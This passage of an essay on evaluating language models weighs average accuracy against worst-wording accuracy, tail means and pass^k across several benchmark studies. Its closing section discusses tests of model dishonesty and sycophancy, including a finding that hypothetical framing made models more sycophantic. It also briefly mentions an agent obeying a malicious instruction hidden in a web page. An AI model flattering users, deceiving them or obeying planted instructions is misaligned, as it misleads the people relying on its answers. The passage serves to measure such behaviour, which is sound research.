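The gap depends on how many wordings are tested, because adding wordings can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. For Llama 2 70B, the gap was 16 points with two wordings, 34 with five and 44 with ten. Cao and colleagues conclude that the scores level off and that ten paraphrases are enough. The scores do level off, but the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score from 9.9 to 9.4, a relative drop of about 5%.

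The gap also adds little to what the standard deviation shows, which averaged 15.6 points per request for this model. Eleven draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.2 standard deviations, and the measured gap spans 2.9. Both the gap and the standard deviation include any chance variation in the replies and the grading.

### Predicting the wording that fails

Cao and colleagues first looked for wordings on which several models did badly. The three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. These figures are close to chance. With eleven wordings per request, three unrelated models would have the same worst wording about 1% of the time, and two would about 9% of the time.

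They also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings. Kendall's W was 0.44 for the Llama models, 0.55 for the Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven. They infer that models from the same family agree more. But W tends to be higher for small groups, and for two models it averages 0.5 even if their rankings are unrelated. Converting W to an average correlation, as with the earlier rankings of models, gives 0.16 for Llama, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.11 for all seven. The apparent extra agreement within families mostly disappears. This strengthens the main conclusion, because if one of these models does badly on a wording, another is hardly more likely to do badly on that wording than on any other.

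Nor could the researchers predict the worst wording from the model itself. They tried several clues:

- Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text. An earlier study had linked low perplexity to good performance, but here the correlation was positive about as often as it was negative.
- The model's internal representation of the prompt. A small network trained on it picked the better of two wordings about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
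- The model's own opinion. Asked which of two wordings would lead it to a more helpful answer, the models chose correctly 50% to 53% of the time. When the choice was between the best and the worst wording, the highest figure was 59%.

These failures may partly reflect luck. If a wording came last because the model happened to write a poor reply, or because the judge was harsh, nothing in the wording could have predicted it. A wording is really bad only if it does badly on repeated runs, and a predictor should try to identify those wordings. The models are also old, and a model from late 2026 may assess prompts better than Llama 2 did.

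The second step is also weaker for questions that many people ask. A company whose help desk handles 200 standard questions can collect the wordings customers use, test them all and fix the ones that fail, but it can't do this for a question nobody has asked before.

The first step also has an exception, because users often notice a failure, such as a program that doesn't run, and reword the request. They need the model to succeed within two or three attempts. Retrying helps less with factual questions, because someone who could recognise a wrong answer often wouldn't have needed to ask.

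### Whether other answers make up for a failure

The third step is hard to dispute from the point of view of someone who received a wrong answer. Alkaeed and colleagues make the point about medicine, where one patient may write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction". If the first patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the second patient's correct one doesn't help them. Alkaeed and colleagues' measure, Worst-Case Instability, is 1 for a question if rewording ever changes whether the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Its average over a test equals best-variant accuracy minus worst-variant accuracy, which is 80 − 20 = 60% in the five-by-three table.

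But the third step doesn't show that a failure should count for more than its frequency. Suppose one user in a thousand chooses a wording that makes the model fail. Nothing repairs that user's wrong answer, but the average already includes it at full weight, as one answer in a thousand.

High stakes are a reason to require very high average accuracy, but they don't by themselves justify giving the worst variant more weight. If every wrong answer costs 10,000 dollars, a model that is wrong 8 times in 100 costs 80,000 dollars and one that is wrong 12 times costs 120,000. The model with the higher average is cheaper, and raising the cost per mistake increases the difference.

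A stronger reason to look below the average is that the same people may consistently use wordings the model handles badly. Suppose a tenth of patients describe their symptoms in everyday language and the model is right for them half the time, while it is right 95% of the time for patients who use medical terms. The average is 90.5%, far above the first group's 50%. Measuring accuracy for each group of users would reveal this problem. Worst-variant accuracy would also fall, but it wouldn't show which users were getting worse answers.

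Software can also use other wordings to repair a failure before the user sees it. Cao and colleagues tried a form of voting in which the model considers all eleven wordings and, at each token, averages the probabilities they produce. The result is a single reply, so the worst and best scores become equal:

| Model | Average before | Worst before | Both after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 22.4 |
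| Llama 2 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 31.4 |

For the 13B model, voting raised the worst score by 12 points and lowered the average by 7, so a developer would have to decide which mattered more. The worst-case gain would probably be smaller in real use, because the model always voted over the same eleven wordings in the test. Real software would have to write its own paraphrases of whatever the user typed, and two users could get different paraphrases and different replies.

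The other remedies did worse. Letting the model rewrite the prompt lowered the average by 10 to 14 points. Training it to give matching replies to paraphrases changed the worst score by −1.5 to +1.2 points.

### Consistency on easy questions

Google's Humanity's First Exam is the most prominent recent attempt to measure reliability directly. Kelly and colleagues argue that people can use a language model for many automated, urgent or critical jobs only if they are confident it will succeed every time, and that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best.

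The strict score is a version of pass^k. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family of four related prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The prompts in a family may differ in objects or layout as well as wording.

The five leading models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% on a lenient score that requires only one success in four attempts, so they were evidently able to do these tasks but didn't do so every time.

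The leading models differ by 12 points on the strict score but by about 2 on the ordinary score. The gap is larger partly because each model has 16 chances to fail. On single tries, the error rates already differed by a factor of nearly two (about 2% against 4%), which is easy to miss when both scores are close to 100%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in the equivalent of about ten of the 136 families. This is more useful to know than either score alone, because a user can learn to avoid a few kinds of task on which a model is unreliable. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, mistakes in perceiving an image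 made up 73% of wrong answers, and 316 of the 544 prompts include an image.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models. People might well do badly on the strict score too, which requires 16 right answers out of 16. That standard makes sense for machines that work without supervision, but people aren't known to meet it.

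### Reliability scores for agents

Researchers who test agents are also concerned with unsupervised work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety engineering to replace the single success rate with twelve measures in four groups: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, which includes limits on how bad an error can be. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

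Neither average nor worst-variant accuracy reflects how harmful errors are unless the scoring accounts for severity. One agent may respond to an unfamiliar wording by asking what the user meant, while another cancels the wrong order. If both responses count as failures, the two agents get the same score, although the second does far more harm.

A high worst-variant score doesn't show that a model is robust to every kind of threat. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and measures, separates robustness to reworded instructions from robustness to attacks, broken infrastructure and changes in the environment. An agent that handles every reworded instruction correctly may still obey a malicious one hidden in a web page.

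### The case for the average

Suppose that people who ask question i choose wording j with probability w_ij. The chance that the next of them gets a right answer is

expected success on question i = sum over wordings of w_ij × Y_ij

where Y_ij is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging over questions, weighted by how often people ask them, gives the share of all users who will get a right answer. This is average accuracy with common wordings counted more heavily than rare ones. If the aim is to give as many right answers as possible, the model with the higher average is the better choice, however bad its worst wordings are.

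Worst-variant accuracy doesn't measure what any user experiences, because no user sends all ten wordings of a question and needs every reply to be right. It also gives a wording that one person in ten thousand would use the same weight as the most common one. And it depends on which wordings the tester includes, since a longer or stranger list produces a lower score for the same model.

Ranking models by worst-variant accuracy alone can even put a plainly worse model first. A model that answers every question correctly in nine out of ten wordings averages 90% but has a worst-variant accuracy of 0%. A model that answers a tenth of the questions correctly in every wording, and gets the rest wrong in every wording, scores 10% on both measures.

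Published averages also depend on an arbitrary list of wordings, and they rarely use the right weights. If a tester has GPT-4 write ten paraphrases and counts each equally, the average may not match any real group of users. The average is less sensitive to the choice of wordings, however, because adding one odd wording to a list of ten can move an item's average by at most about 9 percentage points, while it can change the item's worst-variant result from right to wrong.

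The formula also treats each answer separately. Adding up right answers is reasonable when a mistake in one answer doesn't reduce the value of the others. It is the wrong calculation when several answers must all be right, or when someone chooses the wording to cause a mistake.

### One comparison, different winners

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each in ten equally common wordings. Model A averages 92% and has a worst-variant accuracy of 60%. Model B averages 88% and has a worst-variant accuracy of 82%. These results would produce those scores:

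| | Right in all ten wordings | Right in some | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 questions | 40 questions, in eight wordings each | 0 questions |
| Model B | 82 questions | 12 questions, in five wordings each | 6 questions |

Which model is better depends on what has to go right:

| Use | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person asks a question once | 92.0% | 88.0% |
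| A person spots a wrong answer and tries one other wording | 99.1% | 91.3% |
| Two people ask the same question and both need the right answer | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Three people ask it and all need the right answer | 80.5% | 83.5% |
| Ten people ask it and all need the right answer | 64.3% | 82.0% |
| An adversary picks the wording | 60.0% | 82.0% |

Model A suits someone who wants help with programming, where mistakes are often visible and trying again takes little effort. Its mistakes are spread across many questions, with only a few on each, so rewording a question nearly always works, whereas Model B gets six of the questions wrong in every wording.

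Model B suits an employer whose staff ask a chatbot about their holiday entitlement. If three colleagues compare answers and one differs, the employer has a dispute to settle even though the other two were right. Model B is also easier to restrict, because if a developer tests all ten wordings and withdraws every question with any failure, 82 questions remain for Model B but only 60 for Model A.

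The higher-scoring model changes when the number of people goes from two to three. Every row except the second and the last is the mean of p_i^m, where p_i is the share of wordings of question i that the model answers correctly and m is the number of people. Average accuracy is the result for m = 1, and the result approaches worst-variant accuracy as m grows. Choosing between the two scores is therefore partly a matter of choosing m, and a tester who knows how many answers have to be right together can set m to that number.

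### Low quantiles, tail means and reporting both

Several scores lie between the average and the minimum. The low quantile that Maia Polo and colleagues recommend for templates is one of them. Another is the tail mean, the average over the worst tenth (or some other fraction) of results. In finance it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a cautious way of choosing between possible replies, reports a tail mean beside the ordinary mean. For N results sorted from lowest to highest,

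mean of the worst tenth = (sum of the lowest n results) / n, where n = N / 10, rounded up

Suppose twenty templates are tried with three models:

| Model | Template scores | Average | 10% quantile | Mean of worst tenth | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18 at 80%, two at 60% | 78% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 18 at 80%, one at 60%, one at 0% | 75% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| E | 19 at 80%, one at 0% | 76% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

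The quantile is the same for C and D because it doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are. For E, it is higher than the average. The tail mean falls in both cases, but less sharply than the minimum.

A tail mean can never exceed the average, so a good tail mean guarantees an average at least as good. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses this property to compare programs written by language models, for tasks such as deciding which jobs to admit to a graphics processor. If a new program beats the old one on the average of the worst differences between them, it also beats the old one on average across all inputs. In three case studies, programs designed to improve a tail mean gained 46% to 62% more over the old programs, on the worst 5% of inputs, than programs designed to improve a percentile. The comparison somewhat favours the first group, because both groups were scored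 on the quantity that the first was designed to improve.

For a single question with right-or-wrong marks and many wordings, the mean of the worst fraction t is

tail mean = 1 − (share of wordings that fail) / t, or 0 if that share is larger than t

When the tail mean covers the worst tenth of wordings (t = 0.1), a question that fails in 1% of wordings scores 0.9, one that fails in 5% scores 0.5, and one that fails in 10% or more scores 0. Unlike worst-variant accuracy, this score stabilizes as the tester adds wordings from the same source. With only ten wordings, though, the worst tenth is a single wording, so the tail mean equals the minimum.

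Which model wins can depend on t, the share of worst wordings counted for each question. If a tester scores each question on its worst tenth of wordings and then averages across questions, Model A gets 60% and Model B gets 82%. With the worst half, A gets 84% and B gets 82%. Choosing t means deciding how much weight bad wordings deserve, and a tester should do that before seeing the results.

To measure sensitivity to wording, the tester has to sort the wordings of one item, or whole templates, as in the table above. *DARC* instead takes the lowest tenth of different prompts, which may just be the hardest ones.

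Reporting several figures avoids choosing a single weight. Sadrieh reports average performance with two gaps, one between the best and worst templates for a whole dataset and one between the best and worst wordings of each example. The second gap can be large when the first is zero, as in the five-by-three table. Both are zero for a model that is always wrong, so the average has to be reported too. Du and colleagues instead choose prompts using a lower confidence bound, which combines the average and its variability into one number. This is convenient for automatic selection but doesn't show which of the two was responsible for a prompt's score.

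Most developers would need only "92% average, 60% in all ten wordings" for Model A and "88% average, 82% in all ten wordings" for Model B. Publishing the result for every item and wording would let them work out the rest of the table for their own use.

### Tests of honesty and sycophancy

Many tests of a model's character use a fixed set of prompts to measure, for example, how often it states something it has reason to think false, or how often it flatters users and agrees with their mistakes (sycophancy). If rewording the prompts changes the result, a good score may apply only to the prompts in the test.

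A small five-day project in July 2026 looked at this directly by testing 14 models on honesty, sycophancy and willingness to persuade. The researchers started with only seven prompts and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each in 26 ways, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing. They ran each original 20 times and each rewrite four times, and language models graded the replies.

A rewrite that made one model look worse often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on another. More capable models weren't clearly steadier, and larger changes to the prompt didn't clearly have larger effects. On the sycophancy test, however, nearly all the models' scores changed more after a rewrite than between repeats of the original prompt. The evidence for this was weaker for honesty and persuasion.

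One change, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. Hypothetical framing is a doubtful paraphrase, since a model may reasonably treat an imagined case differently from a real one. The project suggests that wording can matter in these tests, but seven prompts are far too few to show how much.

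Whether the average or the worst variant matters more depends on the claim a developer wants to make. An average over realistic wordings is the right evidence for "Users will rarely meet flattery", which is a claim about frequency. "This model does not deceive users" covers every ordinary way of asking, so a single such wording that reliably produces deception refutes it, even if the average score is 99%. A test with one fixed wording is poor evidence for either claim.

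Chance makes the second claim difficult to test. Suppose a model is dishonest in 10% of its replies whatever the wording. If a tester tries 26 wordings four times each, there is about a 75% chance that at least one wording will produce dishonest replies half the time or more. That wording would look like a serious weakness, although it is no worse than the others. The tester can check by running that wording again, perhaps 50 times, and reporting only the rate in the new runs. If the rate drops to about 10%, the first result was bad luck, and if it stays near 50%, the wording makes the model less honest.
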